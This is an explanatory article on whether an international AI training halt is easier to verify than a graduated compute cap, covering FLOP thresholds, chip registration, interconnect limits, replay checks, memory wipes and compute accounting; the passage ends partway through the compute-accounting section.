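# Is a total AI training halt easier to verify than a graduated compute cap?

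## What would a training halt and a graduated compute cap each forbid?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could impose a training halt or a graduated compute cap, either of which would limit the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train new models. Under a halt, states would ban almost all new training. Under a graduated cap, they would leave small projects alone, license or monitor larger ones, and ban only the largest. Researchers and campaigners have published several detailed proposals since 2024, none of which is in force, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them.

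The drafters limit compute because they can count it and, to some extent, locate it. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a small number of factories. It is less clear whether rival states could check each other's chips, which depends first on what each rule forbids.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

Current AI models consist of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and then adapt it to particular uses in post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change its parameters.

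A treaty needs a precise definition of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. It defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Improving a prompt does not count because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

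The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses total FLOP as a rough stand-in for what the finished model can do, and FLOP/s as a sign of whether a cluster of chips could carry out a large run at all.

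Speed is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips with as much computing power as an Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or close to 10^15 FLOP/s. The unit is crude because memory speed and the links between chips also limit how much of the nominal speed a training run can use. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out these limits but judge such measures too complicated and variable to trigger a rule.

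MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do. But as MIRI explains in a post defending its numbers, nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Anyone can estimate a run's FLOP in advance. How many FLOP a dangerous model needs is also unknown, though, so every threshold in these proposals is partly a guess.

### Halt, shutdown and cap

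A training halt bans new training above a very low threshold and lets existing models keep running. A full shutdown is stricter because operators switch off or dismantle their AI clusters, which stops inference as well as training. A graduated compute cap sorts training runs into tiers by size and bans only those in the top tier.

People often use "halt" for both of the stricter rules, but the difference matters to inspectors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference. Which powers authorities need depends on what already exists. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, a ban on training does nothing about it, so authorities have to control how people run it.

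A halt that allows inference therefore depends on the judgement that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues made that judgement as of August 2025, when it was not obvious to them that running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They expect monitoring AI use to become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities keep advancing before an agreement starts.

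The same researchers considered the stricter rule, under which states would destroy existing chips and close the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware, and this interval, called breakout time, would let others step in. They decided against the rule because they think states can track chips and check their use, and because the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has. Their text still requires operators to power off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off.

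### The thresholds in the proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals and found that four name thresholds. Two are the MIRI draft and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others are *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which would enforce its limits with controls built into hardware.

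| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored from | Changes to existing models | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Declaration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence if the change raises capabilities | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
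| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals cite, with closer scrutiny for anyone who crosses it. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, which is probably what Al Ramiah and colleagues meant, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

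Regulators have used similar compute thresholds to impose obligations on developers, who may still train models above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and that the United States' AI Diffusion Framework applied requirements to models above 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

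A company with 5,000 H100s might want to answer customers' requests with a model it finished last year, fine-tune that model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and train a successor with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A full shutdown would stop all three. Under the MIRI draft, the company could answer customers' requests while inspectors monitor the chips, would need approval for the fine-tuning, and could not train the successor. Under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*, it could train the successor if it obtained a licence. Both proposals would also require a licence for the cluster itself, because its speed of about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s falls within the range they license.

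### A halt with tiers of its own

The MIRI draft is the best-developed version of a halt, and its rules on training have the same structure as a graduated cap. Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectorate. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They can demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its behaviour worries them. Training above 10^24 is banned, though the inspectorate may authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

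MIRI's two versions of the treaty differ on how freely developers could train in the middle tier. In the one published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run is approved if the developer hears nothing for 30 days, although the inspectorate can extend the period. This is fairly close to a licensing scheme. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run cannot start until both sets of inspectors agree. Either government could therefore stop all medium-sized training by withholding its agreement, which would turn the treaty into a halt at 10^22 FLOP without any change to the text.

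The two main thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A halt and a cap therefore differ in degree, at least among the proposals that anyone has worked out in detail. The factor of a thousand changes which models are banned. According to MIRI, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both would be illegal to train under its draft. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could use about 200 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120B required.

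MIRI, whose proposed halt is the most detailed, had several reasons for setting its threshold so low. It expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, and better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive in the meantime. It also argued for caution under uncertainty, as a driver in fog who knows of a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. It did not choose a low threshold because it would be easier to police. MIRI acknowledges in its post that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, and that it chose not to give this much weight.

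### From a threshold to a number of chips

Inspectors look for chips and buildings, and a treaty limits FLOP. One formula connects them:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × share of the nominal speed in use)

Developers never get the full nominal speed out of a cluster, and half is a common assumption; Scher and colleagues call it realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^24 by that gives roughly 126 million seconds, or four years. The same calculation for other clusters, all at half speed, gives these times:

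| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

MIRI gives two years for the table's first entry instead of four because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. Their treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed 60% of nominal speed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), a set of cost estimates. He then multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which would turn the four years into five. Each of these choices changes an answer by at most about a factor of two, while the thresholds are factors of ten or a thousand apart.

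MIRI's rule would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, whether in one place or connected by fast links, to move into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's start. The limit is high enough to affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and low enough that a group just under it would need years to reach the banned amount of training compute. That group could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in only a week or two. Scher and colleagues accept that people could do this on undeclared chips, so their tier of approved training depends partly on the honesty of small operators.

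A limit on computing speed restricts how much compute a training run can use in a given time. The ban above 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would need six years to reach the plan's limit of 10^27 FLOP. Either limit alone would stop most very large runs. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference. The appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines an "inference compute rate" as the compute behind each new output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. His cap would therefore restrict how much hardware a finished model may use, which a training halt would not.

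### Verification and its three tasks

Al Ramiah and colleagues use taxes to distinguish governance, enforcement and verification. Governance is writing the tax code, enforcement is withholding tax from wages or collecting arrears, and verification is the audit. Verification has to establish more between states, because neither side will accept the other's own reports. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure neither. Under their draft, each government may gather its own evidence, by satellite and other intelligence methods as well as through inspectors on the ground. This also benefits a state that keeps the rule, since it needs some way to convince a suspicious rival.

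Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verification into three tasks, and any rule based on compute creates all of them.

Once chips are in a monitored facility, inspectors must make sure nobody there runs a forbidden workload. They can use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and replay, which means rerunning some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Under a cap, they must tell a lawful training run from one that is too large or uses a forbidden technique, while under a pure halt they must tell inference from training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to stay manageable as thresholds fall, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can always cut the power as a last resort. They expect this only for specialised AI chips, and leave open whether outside measurements can fully cover older chips without built-in security.

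The choice between a halt and a cap makes little difference to tracking new chips, since the factories and the chips are the same under both. Every new AI chip has to go from the factory into a monitored facility. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and colleagues caution that China's domestic industry is growing. If tracking failed, states could stop chip production, and Barnett and colleagues think rivals could easily verify this independently.

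Companies and governments already own millions of chips, and states enforcing an agreement would have to find the ones nobody declares. If states can track new production, this search is mainly a problem in the agreement's first months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds drop, because a small data centre looks like any other building. They estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

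The choice of rule matters most when inspectors search for hidden clusters. A cluster that runs for a year at half speed needs about 64,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 64 to reach 10^24. Inspectors enforcing a ban at the lower figure would therefore have to find a few racks of servers instead of an enormous cluster. The cap's advantage shrinks if states also mean to enforce its lower tier. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit an unlicensed run of 10^25 FLOP, which about 640 hidden H100s could complete in a year at the same speed. That is far fewer than satellites can reliably find.

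## When is a large cluster a violation in itself?

Verification is easiest when finding something is enough to show that a state has broken the rules. Supporters of a halt think this could apply to AI clusters. A large cluster is hard to hide, and if the rules allow no lawful use for it, inspectors don't need to find out what it was computing.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that large AI data centres are physically easy to identify. An AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much as a small city. Anyone who went inside would immediately recognise its purpose: "It's not like their purpose could be hidden from international monitors". *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025),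 a brief from a United Nations advisory board, likewise says computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up so much physical space and equipment.

Counting chips also protects secrets, because an inspector who only counts chips doesn't need to see the code or parameters of AI models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that by the time states need such checks, the code and parameters could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

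AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives a different argument for a halt. The group, which forecasts AI progress, lists four ways to slow development in the United States. It starts with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, because that would be "relatively simple" to enforce. Companies could be required to use their computing power only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Regulators then wouldn't need to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, which the group thinks would be very difficult.

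This proposal is for domestic rules, though. The American government can punish companies and send in auditors with the same access as senior staff, and the group doubts that companies would tamper physically with their own data centres. A state that wanted to break a treaty might well tamper with its own. AI Futures Project thinks that if states had not prepared for an international pause, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because better checks would take too long to set up.

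### The existence test and the use test

In an existence test, inspectors establish that a cluster is there, or is running, when it shouldn't be. They can do this with satellite images, a count of the chips or an electricity meter. In a use test, they establish what the cluster is computing, which requires some information about the work itself. Scher and Thiergart explain that this information is hard to get because training and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic operations.

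The argument that visitors would recognise a data centre covers only whether one exists. A visitor could see thousands of AI chips in racks without knowing whether they were answering customers' questions or training a new model. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website concedes that confirming that chips only run existing, less capable models "would be a challenge, but not an insurmountable one".

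The three rules differ in which test they require:

| Rule | A large cluster at a declared site | A large cluster that nobody declared |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | A violation if it draws power, or if it still exists where the rule requires dismantling | A violation |
| Training halt with inference allowed | Lawful, so inspectors must check that it only runs existing models | A violation if the agreement requires registration |
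| Graduated compute cap | Lawful, so inspectors must check what it trains, how much compute each run uses and whether the run has a licence | A violation if the agreement requires registration |

Only a full shutdown makes every large cluster a violation in itself. Under the pause that AI Futures Project calls simple, a violation depends on how the cluster is used. Auditors would have to confirm that the inference a company reports really is inference for outside customers, and that the company isn't training on the results.

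### Switching off as proof

Switching chips off is the simplest way to prove that nobody is training on them. The operator disconnects the data centre from its main and backup power, and inspectors check that it draws no electricity. They would also need to know about any generators on site, and might use thermal imaging. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year, but expect many of the more sophisticated checks to need several years of development. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on cutting the power as a last resort, because an operator can do it for a whole facility from a single point.

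It works less well when AI chips share a building with other computers. The building then draws power for lawful reasons, and disconnecting it would cut off services unrelated to AI. The MIRI draft therefore tells states to avoid housing the two together.

Scher and Thiergart would nevertheless reserve shutdowns for emergencies and transitions. AI systems may be producing a lot of economic value or supporting critical services, so shutting them all down could do serious damage. They would rather let chips keep doing permitted work and check how they are used, although they acknowledge that most of the methods for this aren't ready. More access can partly make up for immature technology, because an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a new kind of chip. But states would have to accept that this access puts their secrets at risk, and an existence test avoids that risk.

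*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also describes powering chips off as a last resort. It would end the income from inference and make any restraint on AI much more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to accept an agreement that lets permitted work continue. In the MIRI draft, the right to keep using AI chips under supervision is a reward for joining. A graduated cap could include the draft's fallback of powering off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

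### Registration draws the line

Suppose inspectors find 5,000 unreported H100s in a warehouse. The warehouse would violate the MIRI draft, which requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents. It would also be illegal under the two proposals that allow training up to 10^27 FLOP, since *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters from about 100 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* from about 1,000. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips had computed under any of the three proposals.

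A duty to register large clusters makes an unregistered one a violation in itself, and a cap can include that duty as easily as a halt can. Barnett argues more broadly that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Even for a modest slowdown, a government has to know where the chips are if it wants high confidence that others are slowing down too.

How clear the rule is depends on how it defines a cluster. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building with eight H100s each, which an inspector can check by counting the 24 chips. Chips in different places also form a cluster if they are connected by fast links, whose speed an inspector can measure, or if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together". To apply that last condition, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, so the registration rule depends in small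 part on how the chips are used.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a cheat could exploit the draft's registration limit by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft already banned this, but if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny doing anything wrong. MIRI responded by extending registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and left the training threshold unchanged. It estimates, from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments, that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a run and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites.

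Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. People use AI chips for physics and weather simulations, and intelligence agencies may own large clusters that have nothing to do with AI. The MIRI draft would cover these clusters but allow foreign inspectors less access to the most sensitive ones. Barnett warns that states may not let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. If an agreement exempted those data centres, a large undeclared cluster might be lawful even under a halt.

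A training threshold near zero adds nothing for clusters above the registration limit, because an undeclared cluster of that size is already illegal. Below the limit, it bans more training but doesn't make that training easier to detect, because owning a few chips remains lawful. A ban at 10^22 FLOP, for example, would apply to many small operators whom nobody monitors. States could make smaller undeclared clusters illegal by lowering the registration limit. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision, but they already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

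A low training threshold gives states a reason to register small clusters. A state worried only about runs of 10^27 FLOP could ignore a cluster of 16 H100s, which in practice could never complete one. This is probably why halts and strict registration tend to appear together. A state could still combine a high training limit with strict registration, for instance if it expected to lower the limit later.

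### What counts towards a run

A halt does make one part of the use test easier. If all training is illegal, inspectors only have to show that some took place. Under a cap, they also have to show that a run was too large. That requires agreement on what counts as part of the run, which developers could dispute in several ways.

During training, chips often recompute intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer reports a run of 10^25 FLOP while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the rule counts every operation, two developers could train the same model and only the less efficient one would break the limit. If it counts only the necessary operations, a developer could disguise another run as recomputation. The gap in the example is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the amount at which MIRI's ban begins.

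A developer could also split a training run between data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that each part could obey a limit on cluster size while the whole run exceeds the limit on training. To detect this, inspectors would have to link records from different places and times. The developer could reply that the parts were separate experiments, and sometimes that would be true.

Fine-tuning makes it unclear when a run ends. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^26 and improve it a few months later with another 4 × 10^26. Each run would be lawful, but together they would exceed the ceiling. Counting earlier compute toward the limit isn't always sensible either. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If their draft counted that compute, even the smallest adjustment to one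 of these models would be illegal. Their separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for changes to existing models applies to each run, so ten runs just below it would add up to almost 10^24. Inspectors could stop the series only by refusing to approve the later runs.

Developers can use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data, and it is unclear whether that work counts toward a compute cap. Generating the data is inference, but the new model may depend on it. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, raises the same problem. The new model's own training can be fairly small because the compute-heavy work went into the older model. AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. A cap that counted only the final run would miss much of what made such a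 model capable, while one that included the older model's training might count the same compute again for every model that learned from it.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify, because much of the computation can be inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the parameters change only afterward. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training, so the attempts probably count as training when one developer does everything. AI Futures Project worries that an outside company could generate and grade the attempts, then send the results back. Inspectors there would see only inference, and the company's managers could say they were serving a customer.

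A halt would settle most of these arguments while it lasted, since nobody could lawfully use the data or the graded attempts to train a large model. But companies could still prepare for its end by generating training data early and storing it, which AI Futures Project names as one of the biggest pitfalls of its own proposed pause. The group suggests that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use, and auditors would have to check those promises too.

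MIRI's version would also leave some counting disputes in its tier of monitored training. A developer who declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and recomputed half of it would have performed 1.2 × 10^24 operations, exceeding the limit of 10^24. Only a ban on all training would avoid such disputes, but it would also prohibit a student from fine-tuning a small model on one chip.

The low threshold also makes it harder to verify that a declared site is complying. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run that broke a ceiling of 10^27 would use more than 60% of that, which would be difficult to disguise as other work. A run of 10^24 would use about 0.06%, so inspectors would need to verify almost everything the site did all year to rule it out by accounting for the chips' time. A cap that requires a licence from 10^25 FLOP is only somewhat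 easier to enforce, since an unlicensed run of that size would use about 0.6%.

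## How would inspectors check a data centre they know about?

Under either a cap or a halt that allows inference, inspectors at a declared site need to test how the chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the research organisation RAND, splits this job into three questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work was permitted, and whether the chips did anything else.

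Rival states couldn't answer these questions with much confidence today. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate facility, verified by both sides, for running confidential checks. Their judgement covers rules on both developing and using AI, so it doesn't show whether a halt or a cap would be easier to verify.

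### Slowing the links between racks

A large training run spreads over many racks, the cabinets that hold servers. Each rack has the computing power of roughly 100 H100s. Groups of servers process different shares of the training data, and each group calculates a gradient, the list of changes it would make to the model's parameters. The groups have to combine their gradients before the next step, so they exchange data constantly. A rack that runs inference communicates far less, since it only receives requests and sends back answers. Inspectors could therefore slow the links between racks until training becomes impractical, and customers would barely notice. Scher and colleagues include such limits among the methods for checking chip use under the MIRI draft.

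*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more network traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of servers has to send and receive that much every step, or more than 250 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips running inference produces at most about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. Training therefore needs at least 100,000 times as much traffic.

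They then tested the idea on four Nvidia A100 chips in two connected servers. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second from one server to the other, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation sent the most data of any kind of inference, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second would have allowed all the inference they tested. They also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. It cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged it. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for that. The researchers suggest sending the model through a server that inspectors trust, which would confirm that the model is permitted before passing it on.

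This experiment supports the claim about traffic better than the claim about enforcement. It used only four chips, far fewer than a data centre has, and the monitor was software running on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the monitor trivially spoofable, but they think the present version could build confidence within one country.

A physical version would be harder to fake. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer suggests unplugging the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and replacing them with ordinary connections that carry 100 megabytes per second. Simple devices on the cables could then confirm that each rack stays below 100 kilobytes per second. He thinks states could make both changes securely with a year's notice.

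The right limit is uncertain because estimates of what inference needs differ. Clymer estimates about 20 kilobytes per second for each rack, based on Google's totals for late 2025 of roughly 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month on 3 million H100-equivalents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure is 70 times higher because it assumes chips running at full capacity, whereas Clymer averages over a whole company. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second might therefore be too low for a busy rack. But even a limit of 1 megabyte per second would make ordinary training impractical, because sending a single gradient for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks and a training run needs at least thousands of these exchanges.

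Link limits don't restrict work inside a rack, where the chips keep their fast connections. A rack of 100 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for one training run, though it would need over 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Link limits therefore make very large runs much harder, but they can't enforce a ban near zero. They also depend on training needing more traffic than inference, and that difference is smaller for training methods that use a lot of inference, such as reinforcement learning.

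Clymer concluded that link limits, combined with the other checks that exist as prototypes, would hardly slow training. He thought any one of three stronger checks would probably make training impractical with current algorithms. Inspectors could reproduce a site's outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or show that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation. When he wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

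### Recording and replaying the work

With link limits alone, inspectors learn only how much data moves. To learn more, they need a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one for a data centre's outer boundary, where it has to cover every connection with the outside world. The operator can keep the recorded data and give inspectors only a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data. If anyone changed the record, the fingerprint would no longer match. The design assumes the site answers outside customers' requests, and the monitoring might degrade that service somewhat.

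Taps work well with slow links. At 100 kilobytes per second, a rack sends less than 9 gigabytes a day, so inspectors could keep a complete record on a memory stick.

In a replay check, the operator declares the model and the program it is running. Inspectors choose requests at random from the record, run them again and check whether the answers match the recorded ones. Since the operator can't predict which requests they will choose, a small sample is enough to expose large-scale cheating. If inspectors replay one answer in a thousand and 5,000 answers are false, their chance of missing all of them is 0.999^5,000, which is less than 1%.

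Honest answers also don't always match when the computation is rerun, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last decimal places and occasionally the next word. Clymer reports that current prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained for this reason, a hundred times his threshold. Software that gives identical results each time would help. Thinking Machines, an AI company, uses such software for its training runs and reports a slowdown of about 5%.

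Engineers are now building larger prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

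States would also have to agree on who owns the machines that replay the work. If inspectors own them, they can read the program and see whether it is training or inference, but they also handle the operator's model and its customers' requests. If the operator owns them, that information stays private, but inspectors see only whether the fingerprints match and would need some other evidence that the work was inference.

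Reuter and colleagues proposed such a sign in 2026. The operator would have to divide its traffic into separate input-output pairs and show that it can reproduce each output from a small input with little computation. Inference meets this test easily, since even a million-token request takes up only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing one step of training a very large model would require the whole state of the training run, which one co-author puts at 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times as much. The idea is promising because inspectors wouldn't have to read any code, but it is too early to say whether it would work against an operator who has time to adapt.

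### Wiping memory and accounting for capacity

Replay checks the data that leaves a rack, and a memory wipe clears data that might remain inside. Inspectors would have the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed starting number, then request pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had kept something else in that space would have to regenerate the missing pieces, which would take too long. Afterwards the operator would reload a permitted model.

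The wipe has to be nearly complete. In Clymer's example, 100 chips have about 19 terabytes of memory (192 gigabytes each), and a small 1-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of it. He therefore wants inspectors to confirm that more than 99.99% of the memory is clean, and doubts that they could do this every few minutes.

Amodo's first test supports his view. Wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped, enough for a hundred copies of a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Most of the difficulty comes from the storage drives, but even without them in the rack, the wipe might take about 43 minutes, still roughly ten times too long.

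Clymer's remaining option is to show that the declared work fills the site's capacity. Inspectors replay a sample of requests, measure the chip time or memory used, scale this up to all the declared requests, and compare the total with the site's capacity. He chose 95% of capacity as the share to account for because he assumed that a developer might have around 5% of its chips hidden elsewhere anyway, so a smaller gap at the declared site would add little.

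Capacity is hard to measure for inference because a chip producing an answer spends much of its time waiting for memory and often uses less than half its arithmetic speed. Even an honest operator could therefore never account for 95% of a site's theoretical FLOP, and inspectors would have to count memory or chip-hours instead. Clymer later became more optimistic about this option and about accurate replay, and expected someone to build prototypes within months.

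### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's parameters secret. Inspectors wouldn't need to own or trust a replay machine.

The obstacle is the computing power that the proofs require. In experiments with very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. Checking only a sample of tokens makes the method more feasible. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove about one token in a billion, and inspectors would choose which ones. But if each proof has to cover all the text before the token, it could take thousands of times more computation, so researchers disagree about whether such a scheme is practical.

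Proofs that need less computation are in development. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the operator commit to a record of every intermediate value in the calculation, and that inspectors then test parts of it. The operator has to make the model's architecture public, which some companies would resist. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that any such proof shows that the declared model ran correctly, but not that a large model ran. The paper also leaves open whether the number formats that reduce the computation needed for proofs are accurate enough for training. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore further from being useful under a cap than under a halt.

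### Compute accounting at sites that train

A site that trains lawfully needs its fast links, so inspectors there can't slow them down. Instead they would compare the work the operator declares with the work its chips could have done. Researchers call this compute accounting. It goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips would log their own activity, regulators would inspect the logs and states would monitor the chip supply chain. Baker and colleagues worked out several versions that rely on separate devices, because they doubt that security features inside current chips are robust.

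The operator first declares its work. For a training run, the declaration includes the code, the data, the final parameters and intermediate results such as checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during training.

Inspectors then replay parts of the run. They pick a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints and train from the earlier one on the declared data. They then check whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 checkpoints and inspectors replay ten of the intervals between them, they need about 1% of the original compute.

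A match shows that the declared recipe leads from one checkpoint to the next. Inspectors also want evidence that the operator ran the whole recipe, so Baker and colleagues list further tests. The data should be in a random order that the operator couldn't choose. The model should have memorised the data it saw most recently better than it otherwise would have. Its performance should improve with compute at roughly the same rate as earlier models' did. Researchers have tried only some of these tests, in a few experiments. Random ordering is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning.

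Finally, inspectors add up the chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak speed in use)

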